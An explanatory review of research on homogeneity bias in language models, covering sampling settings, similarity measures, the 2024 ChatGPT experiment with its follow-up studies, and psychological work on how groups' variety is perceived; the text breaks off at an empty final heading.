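# Why language models portray socially subordinate groups as more alike, and why they struggle to represent diverse viewpoints

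## Background: language models, social groups and measures of sameness

The texts that large language models write about women are often more alike than those they write about men. The same is true of their texts about Black, Asian or Hispanic Americans compared with those about White Americans. When researchers instruct a model to answer survey questions as members of a group, its answers also tend to vary less than those of real members.

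Researchers use the term homogeneity bias when a model portrays members of one group as more alike than members of another. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) reported it for ChatGPT in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*. *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Lin and Li (2025), lists it among the subtler biases of generated text, along with slanted character descriptions and story themes. The bias is hard to spot because it appears only when texts are compared. For example, a hundred stories about Hispanic women may each be flattering but too similar to one another. Studying the bias therefore requires some understanding of why a model gives different texts in response to the same request, and a way to measure how alike those texts are.

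### Where the variety in a model's output comes from

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, the software picks a token, appends it and repeats the calculation. If it always picked the most probable token, the same request would give more or less the same text every time, so it usually samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. With sampling, five hundred requests for a story about an Asian American man yield five hundred stories, which differ more when the model spreads its probabilities more widely at each step.

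Users of many models can change that spread. The most common control is temperature, written T. The model first produces a raw score z for each candidate token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that three candidate words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature (T) of 1. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely word to 0.66, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 0.42. Text is therefore predictable at low temperatures and becomes more varied, and sometimes incoherent, as the temperature rises.

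Another control, top-p or nucleus sampling, comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). The software keeps the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities together pass a threshold p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With p = 0.7 in the example above, the third word drops out and the other two rise to 0.625 and 0.375. An older method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of words instead. Both methods discard improbable words because a model's estimates for them are unreliable, as *EMTeC* (2024), a corpus of readers' eye movements over machine-written text, explains. However, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* reported that text from top-k sampling was "too probable" and used a less diverse vocabulary than human writing.

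Some of the sameness in a model's output may thus come from its sampling settings. Experimenters can check by changing those settings, but on several recent models they can no longer do so and have to use the provider's. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to leave temperature and top-p out of their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

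Training also affects the variety of a model's output. A base model is trained only to predict text, using a very large collection of human writing. Developers then turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT through post-training, which is further training on example instructions, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for good results. Either stage may introduce a bias, and post-training can also weaken one. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Almost all the base models favoured the in-group and disparaged the out-group, while only some of the instruction-tuned models did. But there is evidence that post-training reduces variety. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a review of research on output variation, cites work by Padmakumar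 and He in which essays that people wrote with a post-trained model differed less in meaning than essays they wrote with a base model.

### Dominant groups, subordinate groups and personas

In this literature, a dominant group has more social status and power than the groups around it, and a subordinate group has less. Lee and colleagues treat White Americans and men as dominant, and most of the later studies follow them. The labels describe a group's position within one society, so a Han Chinese man belongs to the dominant ethnic group in Beijing but to a subordinate one in Boston. They don't depend on a group's size. Women count as subordinate although they make up about half of the United States population, and White South Africans were dominant under apartheid although they were a small minority. Psychologists have found that people also tend to see subordinate groups as more uniform,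 which is one reason to suspect that language models learned this tendency from human writing.

To study a group, experimenters have to tell the model which group they mean. One way is to ask for a text about a member, such as a 30-word story about a Hispanic American woman. Another is the persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer or write as a person with stated characteristics. Lee and colleagues quote a typical one from earlier research: "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." A model that is given a persona and then a questionnaire is called a simulated respondent, because it stands in for a human participant.

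Personas can be much more detailed. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,144 personas by combining 26 attributes, from age and country to hobbies and physical appearance. They report that the models kept the most stereotypically salient attributes and dropped the others. If that is right, a long persona prompt may describe a very specific person and still produce responses close to a stereotype.

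The way a prompt signals identity strongly affects a model's responses, perhaps more than the identity itself. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared explicit descriptions, names and earlier dialogue as signals, and measured how each one shifted a model's responses. The shifts for Black and White identities had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, while the shifts for a single group had a correlation of only about 0.66 across different types of signal. Explicit descriptions separated the groups somewhat (a correlation of about 0.89 between the groups), and names hardly at all (about 0.99). A study that uses "Tanisha" and a study that uses "an African American woman" may therefore produce different results even if neither contains an error.

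### Putting a number on sameness

Most studies of homogeneity bias compare whole texts, and to do so they use a second program, an encoder. The encoder turns each text into a sentence embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning or form close together. Treating two such lists u and v as arrows, one can take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

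Cosine similarity is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Pairwise cosine similarity is the average of this value over all pairs of texts about a group.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two. If three stories about one group have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), their pairwise cosines are 0.8, 0 and 0.6, which average 0.47. If three stories about another group have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.28), their cosines are 0.8, 0.96 and 0.94, which average 0.90. The second group's portrayal is therefore more homogeneous by this measure.

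Lee and colleagues collected 500 texts for each prompt, which makes 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. The most similar pair of stories about African American men scored 1.57 standard deviations above the average. Both stories open on a world divided by prejudice and continue with a compassionate hero who overcomes stereotypes. The least similar pair scored 4.98 standard deviations below the average. In one story a man closes his eyes and feels the weight of history, and in the other a man wakes up in a world where colour no longer matters.

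Embeddings mix meaning with form, so two texts can score as similar because they share a sentence pattern. The encoder has also learned from human writing, and Lee and Lai (2024) point out in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4* that it may represent texts about minority groups as more similar regardless of their content. They avoided using an encoder by having GPT-4 fill in a blank with one word or expression, such as the sport that a person with a given name is playing, and then counting the answers.

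Their statistic, the probability of differentiation, comes from social psychology, where researchers use it to measure how varied people think a group is. It gives the chance that two answers drawn at random will differ:

P_d = 1 − Σ p_i²

Here p_i is the share of answers that fall in category i. If ten answers split into five for soccer, three for tennis and two for basketball, P_d is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. If nine are for basketball and one is for tennis, it is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. In Lee and Lai's illustration, the sports for "Victoria" score 0.80 and those for "Tanisha" score 0.55. The measure is easy to interpret but crude, since it counts tennis and badminton as no more alike than tennis and chess.

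Entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, measures much the same thing in bits and gives 1.49 for the 5/3/2 split and 0.47 for the 9/1 split. Both statistics also work on the probabilities inside a model, before it writes anything. *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain* (2025) applied them this way to six models as they wrote stories about groups defined by race and gender. However, a model's uncertainty about the next word is not the same as the variety of its finished stories. Dhingra cites work by Xu and colleagues in which models wrote stories that differed in wording but largely repeated one another's plots.

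The variation in simulated respondents' answers has two parts. Within-group variation is how far members of a group differ from their own group's average. Between-group variation is how far the group averages differ from one another. The between-group share of the total variation, called R², measures how well a person's group predicts their answer.

Suppose four real members of group A answer 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and four members of group B answer 2, 3, 4 and 5. The averages are 2.5 and 3.5, and group membership accounts for a sixth of the variation (R² = 0.17). If a model instead gives 2, 2, 3 and 3 for group A and 3, 3, 4 and 4 for group B, both averages are still right, but R² rises to 0.50 because answers vary less within each group. Flattening (too little variety within a group) can therefore produce over-determination (group membership predicting answers too well) even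 when the model doesn't exaggerate the difference between the averages.

A low R² does not guarantee realism either. Xiao and colleagues gave their personas 131 moral scenarios to judge, and political ideology explained no more than 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model. One model, Qwen3-4B, produced the same rating for every persona on 17 of the scenarios. R² therefore has to be read together with the total variation in the ratings.

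### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Testing whether a model varies less than people do requires human data. Xiao and colleagues gave a 44-item personality questionnaire to eight models under their 1,144 personas and compared the answers with those of 2,058 people. For each item they calculated 1 / Σ p_i², which converts the sum used in the probability of differentiation into an effective number of answer options. People effectively used 3.69 of the five options on average, and seven of the models used between 1.36 and 3.58. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model for role-play, scored lowest and chose the neutral middle option 84 per cent of the time. The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, used more of the scale than people did, but its simulated respondents came close to only 6 per cent of the human ones, so its variety did not match the variety among people. The comparison is rough because the invented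 personas did not mirror the human participants.

This general narrowing is often called mode collapse. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) defines it as an algorithmic bias that makes a model concentrate too heavily on the dominant patterns in its training data and weaken, distort or drop the rest. The paper lists it with data bias and sample bias among the main causes of homogenization. Narrowing is not always a defect. Dhingra argues that a question about the capital of France should get the same answer every time, and that variety is desirable only when the task is to invent something or represent a population.

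Homogeneity bias means that a model's output varies less for some groups than for others. Researchers can test for it by comparing the model's output for different groups, without surveying anyone. This makes the claim easy to test but harder to interpret. Suppose that real members of two groups are equally varied on some question, with a probability of differentiation of 0.70 in each. A model that scores 0.40 for both groups understates the variation in each but shows no homogeneity bias. If it scores 0.70 for the first group and 0.40 for the second, it does show the bias, and the error is entirely in its portrayal of the second group. But if the real figures were 0.70 and 0.40, the same gap would be accurate.

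*A model's answers reflect some groups' opinions more than others'.* Measures of spread cannot detect this, because they don't show which opinion is more common. Nine "agree" answers and one "disagree" give a probability of differentiation of 0.18, and so do nine "disagree" and one "agree". The evidence comes from comparing a model's default answers with surveys of different populations. In several studies that Dhingra reviews, the default answers are closest to the moral and cultural values of the United States and the English-speaking Protestant countries of Europe.

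A model can have all three problems at once, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. A higher temperature may make answers more varied for every group without narrowing the gap between groups. A persona prompt may shift a model's answers from one country's average opinion to another's, but every simulated citizen may still give that average.

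## The 2024 ChatGPT experiment and its repetitions

The claim that language models portray subordinate groups as more alike goes back largely to one experiment. In July 2023, Lee and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model, write short texts about eight groups, which were men and women who were African, Asian, Hispanic or White Americans. A typical prompt was "Write a 30-word story about a Hispanic American woman". Other prompts replaced "story" with one of 12 other formats, including biography, social media profile, self-introduction and horror story. The model wrote 500 texts for each of the 104 combinations of group and format, for a total of 52,000 texts with an average length of 26.6 words.

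The researchers kept the provider's default sampling settings. ChatGPT refused 50 of the requests. Most of these were for horror stories, and most were about African Americans. The researchers replaced the refusals with new texts.

The researchers had registered their questions and main analysis in advance, which left them less room to pick a favourable measure afterwards. They planned to encode the texts with BERT, an early language model, and take the embeddings from its second-to-last layer. They compared each text only with the other 499 from the same prompt, so horror stories about Asian American men were never compared with biographies. They then expressed each cosine similarity in standard deviations from the overall average. To compare the groups, they used a mixed-effects model, a regression that here gave each text format its own baseline, because texts in some formats, such as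 self-introductions, tend to resemble one another whoever they are about.

### Gaps by race and by gender

Texts about all three minority groups were more alike than texts about White Americans. The gap was 0.33 standard deviations for African Americans, 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were also more alike than texts about men, but by only 0.037 standard deviations.

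These differences are modest, and the groups' scores overlap heavily. If the scores followed bell curves, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more similar than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the figure would be about 51 per cent.

Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other ways of making embeddings, which they had not registered in advance. They tried another layer of BERT, two layers of the related model RoBERTa, and three encoders built for comparing sentences (the last three rows below). The first three columns of numbers show each minority's gap over White Americans, and the last shows women's gap over men.

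| Encoder | African American | Asian American | Hispanic American | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, second-to-last layer (registered) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.037 |
| BERT, third-to-last layer | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.049 |
| RoBERTa, second-to-last layer | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa, third-to-last layer | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.087 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.090 |
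| all-distilroberta-v1 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.069 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.036 |

The race gaps keep their direction throughout, although the Hispanic gap more than doubles between the first row and the fifth. Its size may be uncertain because some of the Hispanic texts were probably partly in Spanish. A later topic analysis found a cluster of Spanish words ("hola", "mujer", "soy"). Scores for Hispanic Americans were also unusually spread out, with standard deviations of 1.34 for men and 1.25 for women, against 0.79 to 0.95 for the other groups. A mixture of languages would produce some very dissimilar pairs, and encoders may differ in how they handle them.

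The gender gap is less stable. On the registered measure, ChatGPT portrayed women as more alike than men by 0.12 among Hispanic Americans and by about 0.01 among African and Asian Americans, with no difference among White Americans. Hispanic Americans therefore account for more than four fifths of the overall gap. Under the other encoders, women were still portrayed as more alike among Hispanic Americans (by 0.13 to 0.28) and African Americans (by 0.01 to 0.08). The direction of the gap varied by encoder for White Americans (from 0.11 one way to 0.04 the other) and Asian Americans (from 0.10 one way to 0.04 the other). The evidence that ChatGPT portrayed women in general as more alike is thus much weaker than the evidence about race.

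The researchers also checked whether repeated identity words alone explained the gaps. They deleted every word that signalled race or gender and measured again with BERT. The race gaps barely changed (0.34, 0.28 and 0.18), and the gender gap doubled to 0.073.

### How much of the gap comes from stories of hardship

Texts may resemble one another simply because they share a theme. Lee and colleagues looked for themes with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together, and settled on 15 topics. The two most common topics concerned hardship, with words such as "adversity", "barrier" and "resilience". One or the other was the main topic in 41.9 per cent of the texts about African Americans, 26.2 per cent about Asian Americans, 18.7 per cent about Hispanic Americans and only 3.6 per cent about White Americans.

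Other researchers have found the same theme. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested four models that take images as well as text, and found references to low-income families and "overcoming obstacles" in responses to images of Black people. It did not measure how alike the responses were.

To test whether mentions of hardship explained the whole gap, the researchers reran all 104 prompts with an instruction not to mention discrimination, hardship or adversity. The share of texts about minority groups containing "adversity" or "barrier" fell from 24.8 to 3.0 per cent. These texts were still more alike than those about White Americans, with gaps of 0.15 for African Americans, 0.16 for Asian Americans and 0.30 for Hispanic Americans.

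The gap roughly halved for African and Asian Americans and grew for Hispanic Americans. The comparison is approximate because each set of scores has its own standard deviation, and because the follow-up had only 100 texts per prompt, which pilot tests had shown to give less stable estimates than 500. Still, it suggests that hardship accounts for a good part of the sameness in texts about African and Asian Americans, but little or none of it in texts about Hispanic Americans. Texts about Hispanic Americans may have had other themes in common. For instance, one of the 15 topics combined dancing, salsa and the name Maria.

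Two more checks gave the same result. When the prompt asked for a story about a chef preparing a special meal for a loved one, none of the minority texts contained "adversity" or "barrier", yet they were still more alike than the White ones. The minority texts were also more alike among texts that were mainly about hardship, though that comparison included only about 470 White texts (3.6 per cent of 13,000).

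The researchers had also expected texts about White Americans to cover a wider range of topics, but the texts did not. The five most common topics covered 70 per cent of the White texts, against 68 per cent for African Americans, 57 for Asian Americans and 54 for Hispanic Americans. Privilege was a stock theme in the White texts, mentioned in seven of 20 randomly chosen stories about White American men in the paper's appendix. The extra variety that the encoders detected in the White texts must therefore lie in something finer than topic, such as the particular events or the sentence structure. The finding that texts about the other groups were more homogeneous does not mean that they covered fewer topics.

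### Thirteen million pairs from 52,000 texts

The statistics are less conclusive than they look, because the paper's calculation treats 12,974,000 pairs as separate observations when they all come from 52,000 texts. Each text enters 499 pairs, so if ChatGPT writes one very odd biography, 499 scores drop together. For African Americans, this calculation gives a standard error of 0.00065, which makes the gap of 0.33 more than 500 times its standard error.

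The size of the error depends on how strongly two pairs are correlated when they have a text in common. Call that correlation r. For n texts per prompt, the correct variance of the average similarity exceeds the one calculated from independent pairs by a factor of

1 + 2(n − 2)r

With 500 texts, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 996r. An r of 0.1 would make the variance about 100 times larger and the standard error about 10 times larger. Since r cannot exceed 0.5, the standard error can be understated by a factor of at most 22.

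The race gaps would remain clear even in the worst case. The standard error for African Americans would rise to about 0.015, still far below the gap of 0.33, and the Hispanic gap of 0.18 would also be clear. The overall gender gap would be about three and a half times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence but no longer overwhelming. The gender gaps among African and Asian Americans would become too small to distinguish from chance. The paper reports z-scores (estimates divided by their standard errors) of 10.8 and 14.5 for these gaps, but with r at only 0.1 they fall to about 1.1 and 1.5.

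Resampling whole texts would show how uncertain the gaps are without requiring a guess at r. For each prompt, an analyst would draw 500 texts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average similarity, leaving out any pair made up of a text and its own copy. Repeating this a thousand times would give a thousand estimates of each gap, and their spread would measure the uncertainty. The gaps would stay about the same, but with wider margins of error.

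Even correct margins of error would cover only random variation among texts generated from these 104 prompts. The regression assumes that each gap is the same in every format, as Lee and colleagues expected. To judge whether a new format would show the gap, an analyst would have to estimate how much the gap varies among the 13 formats by resampling formats as well as texts. Neither procedure could show whether the gap would appear with a different model or a different way of naming the groups.

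Text length is another possible source of error. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites two papers in which longer inputs scored as more similar. The ChatGPT texts varied little in length (a standard deviation of 2.7 words), so the effect was probably small, but the paper does not report length by group.

The experiment also had no human-written texts for comparison. It shows that ChatGPT's stories about African Americans were more alike than its stories about White Americans, but not whether they were more alike than stories people would write from the same prompts, or whether people would produce a smaller gap. A baseline would require several hundred writers, ideally from all the groups concerned, each answering a few of the prompts. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) did include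 people, but used questions about identity and opinion instead of stories. All four of its models gave less varied answers than the human participants, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five answer options in 100 responses. These results establish that the models flatten groups, but not that they flatten some groups more than others.

### Faces instead of labels

Members of the same team later tested vision-language models, which accept images along with text. With photographs, researchers can signal race and gender without naming either in the prompt. They can also vary how typical of a group a person looks, which depends on skin tone, hair texture and facial features.

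*Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) used 40 standardised photographs, ten each of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. A panel of 415 people rated how Black or White, and how male or female, each face looked. Four models (GPT-4 Turbo, BLIP-3, Ovis1.6 and Llama-3.2) then wrote 50 stories per photograph about "this American person's typical day".

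In all four models, stories about women were more alike than stories about men, by at least 0.19 standard deviations. Photographs of more typically male or female faces also led to more uniform stories. The race gap went the other way in three models, with stories about White people more alike than those about Black people by at least 0.15 standard deviations. Ovis1.6 showed no significant difference by race.

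This is the opposite of the pattern in the ChatGPT texts, where the race gap was solid and the gender gap was slight. The models, the prompt and the length of the stories all changed along with the way group identity was signaled, so no single cause stands out. The words "African American" may lead models to write about race, with stock themes of barriers and resilience, while a photograph and a request for a typical day may not. Whatever the reason, the reversal is evidence against the idea that models portray a group as uniform simply because it has lower status.

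Familiar stereotypes also did not fully explain the sameness. All four models wrote more uniformly about women, but the researchers found no topic that all four linked more with one gender. For race, the only consistent association was between Black people and basketball.

In *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals*, Lee and Jeon (2024) looked at differences among Black people. They chose ten pairs of computer-generated faces of men and ten of women. Each pair showed the same fictional person with less and more typically Black features, which kept other aspects of the face constant. They again collected 50 stories per image. A version revised in March 2025 gives results for three models. BLIP-3 described the pictures instead of telling stories, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to write about a real-looking face.

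Faces that looked more typically Black led to more uniform stories in every model, but the effects were small, at 0.044 standard deviations for GPT-4o mini, 0.15 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.080 for Llama-3.2. In GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2, the effect came almost entirely from women's faces and was close to zero, though slightly negative, for men's. In GPT-4 Turbo, the effect was similar for both genders.

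The gap between women and men was larger, at 0.63 for GPT-4o mini and 0.40 for Llama-3.2. The figure for GPT-4 Turbo is doubtful, because its column in the table of gender results is identical to the column for facial features. In a separate analysis in the same paper, the gap for that model is about 0.23. In two of the most similar stories, a woman called Maya starts a community garden in a bustling city.

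The two face studies have conflicting results on race. In the photograph study, how typically Black or White a face looked made no significant difference in three of the models, and in Llama-3.2 more typical faces went with less uniform stories. With the generated faces, the same model wrote more uniform stories about the more typically Black version. The generated faces allow better experimental control, but they include no White people, so they can't be used to measure the gap between races. Only the greater uniformity of stories about women recurs in every model across both studies.

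### Tests by other researchers

Most of this work comes from one small group of collaborators. The closest independent test is *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), by Lutz, Sen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Mannheim. They gave persona prompts to five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families and asked for self-descriptions and social media bios. Their 15 groups combined five racial or ethnic categories with three genders, including nonbinary people. They sampled 100 responses per prompt, removed identity words repeated from the prompt, and measured the average distance between the responses' embeddings with an encoder that the earlier studies had not used.

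Self-descriptions by nonbinary personas were the least varied, and those by male personas were among the most varied. Those by Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas varied less than those by personas of other racial and ethnic groups. These Mannheim results fit a guess Lee and colleagues made in 2024, that the bias would be stronger for smaller groups such as Middle Eastern Americans and nonbinary people.

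They support the original finding only in part. Lutz and colleagues do not single out Black or Asian personas as less varied, although African Americans had the largest gap in the ChatGPT experiment. They also rescaled the scores within each model to show how the groups rank, so the sizes of any differences cannot be compared with 0.33 or 0.18. Language complicates the Hispanic result here too. When an English prompt asked one OLMo model to think of a Hispanic person, the model wrote 98.8 per cent of its self-descriptions for that persona in a language other than English.

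The available studies that look beyond race and gender in the United States measure problems related to homogeneity. Dhingra distinguishes erasure, in which a group hardly appears in a model's output, from stereotyping, in which it appears in a reduced form. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) deals with erasure. GPT-4 wrote stories about rituals in four Indian states, and the General castes, the category outside India's official lists of disadvantaged castes and tribes, were overrepresented relative to their share of the population. These counts don't measure how alike the characters from the other castes were.

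*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) measures how much a model's response changes when the prompt specifies an identity, covering disability, religion, migration and several other characteristics. Responses for able-bodied, native-born and Caucasian personas were closest to the response with no identity specified. This shows which identities a model assumes by default, but not how varied its portrayal of each group is. A Brazilian study of image captions, *When AI Describes Race?*, found a similar default, where models often left white people's race unstated and named other people's.

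There appear to be no direct tests of homogeneity bias by caste, religion, disability or nationality, and none that use prompts in a language other than English.

Newer models have been studied just as little. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, tested six models and again found the bias when they measured sentence similarity, while Lee and Lai found that it was not robust when GPT-4 answered in single words. Later work has measured similarity without comparing social groups. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) applied 25 measures of similarity and found that individual models' outputs are increasingly repetitive, even as different models grow less alike on many of the measures.

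There also appears to be no published test of the gap on the frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude 5 Sonnet. Such a test would be possible even on models with a fixed temperature, since the original experiment used the default settings. The original's 52,000 texts total about 1.4 million words, which is a small amount for a current model to generate.

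## The view that models inherit the bias from human writing

The most common explanation of the result Lee and colleagues reported in 2024 is that models learn the bias from human writing. The full title of their paper hints at this, ending with "Consistent with a Bias Observed in Humans". People tend to see subordinate groups as more alike than dominant ones, so a model that predicts human writing well would portray these groups the same way. Lin and Li make the argument more generally in their survey, saying that models trained on large amounts of internet text can inherit its biases and sometimes amplify them.

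For human writing to explain homogeneity bias, people must see socially subordinate groups as more alike, their writing must reflect this, and models must learn the bias from that writing rather than from another part of their training. For more than forty years, psychologists have studied how people judge groups. There is much less evidence about how those judgements affect writing, and almost none about whether models learn the bias from it.

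### How varied people think groups are

In early research on how alike people think members of a group are, Quattrone and Jones (1980) reported that people judge other groups to be more uniform than their own, a tendency now known as the out-group homogeneity effect. Later studies found the effect for gender, age, race and college majors. In a typical test, participants spread a hundred imaginary members of a group along a scale from "very introvert" to "very extrovert". Linville, Fischer and Salovey (1989) used distributions like these to calculate the probability of differentiation, the statistic that Lee and Lai later applied to GPT-4.

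*Perceptions of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability* (Mullen and Hu, 1989) pooled the earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that the effect is real but small. Most of the difference arose because participants placed the other group slightly to the uniform side of the scale's midpoint. The smaller a person's own group was, the more varied the other group tended to seem by comparison.

The result also depends on which measure researchers use. Devos, Comby and Deschamps (1996) explain in *Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability* that some methods measure dispersion, such as the distance between a group's highest and lowest members on some trait. Others measure stereotypicality, which is high when people think most members have the group's stereotypical traits and few have the opposite ones. The two seem to be unrelated, so someone may think a group's members vary widely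 and still stereotype them strongly. The review's table of studies leaves out those that found no difference, so it can't show how often the effect fails to appear.

Out-group homogeneity could not by itself explain the pattern in ChatGPT's texts. If everyone saw other groups as more uniform than their own, Black and White writers would each portray the other group's members as more alike, and the overall bias would depend on which group had written more. The comparison with ChatGPT relies on a later finding that a group's social status also affects how alike its members seem.

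*They all look alike, but so do we … sometimes* (Lorenzi-Cioldi, 1993) tested the role of status with a memory task. Men and women saw 12 photographs of settings, such as a restaurant kitchen or a home kitchen, each paired with a male or female silhouette, and then tried to reconstruct the pairs from memory. Confusing two silhouettes of the same sex counted as a failure to tell members of that group apart. Men consistently made more of these errors about women than about men. Women did not consistently make more errors about either sex, but they made more with domestic scenes than with public ones.

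Lee and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this research, that members of subordinate groups see their own group as the more uniform one. If that is right, members of both groups agree about which group is more varied, and it matters less who does the writing. The women in this experiment lacked the men's bias, but they did not see their own group as more uniform.

*Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism* (Judd, Park and colleagues, 1995) provides more direct evidence. In one study, 46 Black and 48 White first-year students at the University of Colorado judged the Black and White students in their year. For each of 17 attributes, they marked where the highest and lowest members of each group would fall. Both Black and White participants gave White students the wider range on average. The difference was about 5 per cent among White participants and under 2 per cent among Black participants.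 A second study, about Black and White Americans in general, found the same pattern.

But the participants also judged White students to be more stereotypical than Black students. Black participants estimated that stereotypical attributes were 31 percentage points more common than the opposite attributes among White students, and 26 points more common among Black students. For White participants, the differences were 19 points for White students and 15 for Black students. White participants may have been reluctant to stereotype Black students openly. Judd and colleagues found no sign of concealment when they timed reactions to positive and negative words, but those reaction times measured how much participants liked each group, not how varied they thought it was.

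Other experiments on status have produced mixed results. Boldry and Gaertner (2006), in *Separating Status from Power as an Antecedent of Intergroup Perception*, gave groups different status but equal power, and found that status alone changed how varied they seemed. Brauer (2001) noted that findings conflict on whether high-status or low-status people are more likely to see out-groups as homogeneous. Higher standing also does not always make a group look more varied. Badea et al. (2012) found that people saw winning groups as more uniform than losing ones, regardless of the groups' actual variety, apparently because winners seemed more cohesive.

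### Why powerful groups might look more varied

The most common explanation of out-group homogeneity is familiarity. People meet more members of their own group, in more situations, so they can recall more individuals when asked how varied the group is. Familiarity doesn't easily explain why members of a subordinate group would see their own group as the more uniform one. It is a somewhat better explanation where one group is a large majority. The Black students in Colorado reported having had more White friends at high school than the White students had Black friends (4.3 against 2.2 on a seven-point scale). Familiarity could therefore make White people look varied to nearly everyone. However, Judd and colleagues cite earlier research in which differences in familiarity did not account for the effect.

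Fiske (1993) proposed that people watch those who control their pay or grades and learn to tell them apart, while the powerful have less reason to study the people below them. Lorenzi-Cioldi suggested instead that people share a norm of treating high-status people as individuals. Simon and Brown (1987) argued that members of a minority may also emphasise what they have in common for the sake of solidarity.

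These explanations all concern perception, but powerful people may actually behave in more varied ways, since they are freer to ignore what others expect of them. Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002) tested this in *Effects of Power on Perceived and Objective Group Variability* with 80 students, in laboratory sessions of eight. After a sham test, the experimenters randomly made four students in each session "judges" and the other four "workers". Each judge could add a dollar to every worker's base pay of six dollars. Both groups discussed where to put a toxic waste facility, and all the students described themselves briefly. They then rated one another on traits such as "creative" and "stubborn".

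In a second study, 78 other students watched recordings of the sessions. Only half of the viewing groups learned that the judges had power over the workers. The table shows the average range of the ratings each set of raters gave the four judges and the four workers on nine-point scales.

| Raters | Range for judges | Range for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Workers | 2.30 | 1.94 |
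| Observers who knew about the power | 3.10 | 2.74 |
| Observers who did not know | 3.35 | 2.83 |

Workers saw more variety among the judges than among themselves, while the judges saw no significant difference. The observers' results are the most informative because the observers belonged to neither group. The ranges they gave were 13 to 18 per cent wider for the judges, and knowing about the power made no significant difference. The judges had also talked about themselves for longer (35 seconds against 30) and mentioned slightly more traits and interests.

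The evidence for a real difference in behaviour is not strong. The observers' result was barely significant (p = 0.048), although one component in a finer breakdown of the ratings gave stronger evidence (p = 0.012). Observers saw no difference when they rated how similar the members of each group were overall. Observers who knew nothing about the power difference still tended to rate judges as better supervisors and workers as better subordinates, though not significantly. They may have sensed who was in charge, so their ratings could still reflect an assumption about powerful people. Brauer and Bourhis (2006), who discuss several studies of power, conclude that powerful groups do behave more variably and that observers exaggerate the difference.

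### Whether "bias" is the right word

If powerful groups really are more varied, a perception or text that reflects this is partly accurate. It helps to separate four quantities. Let V₀ be the true difference in variety between a dominant and a subordinate group, V₁ the difference that people perceive, V₂ the difference in what they write, and V₃ the difference in a model's texts. Then

V₃ = V₀ + (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂)

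The equation is true by definition, and nobody has measured all four quantities on one scale, but it helps separate the different things people mean by "bias". A psychologist asking about accuracy means V₁ − V₀, the amount by which people exaggerate. In research on language models, homogeneity bias usually means only that V₃ is above zero. According to the inheritance view, V₃ − V₂ is small because the gap was already in the training text. That could be true whether the text was accurate or prejudiced.

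The laboratory result does not establish that V₀ is above zero for White and Black Americans. The students held power for a single session, and the researchers observed them only then. Someone who is guarded in front of a boss may behave quite differently at home, and a story about a Hispanic woman can draw on any part of her life. But the experiment suggests how unequal power could reduce variety in the written record even when writers are not prejudiced. Court records and workplace reports, for example, often capture people in situations where they have little freedom to be themselves.

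### Routes from perception into text

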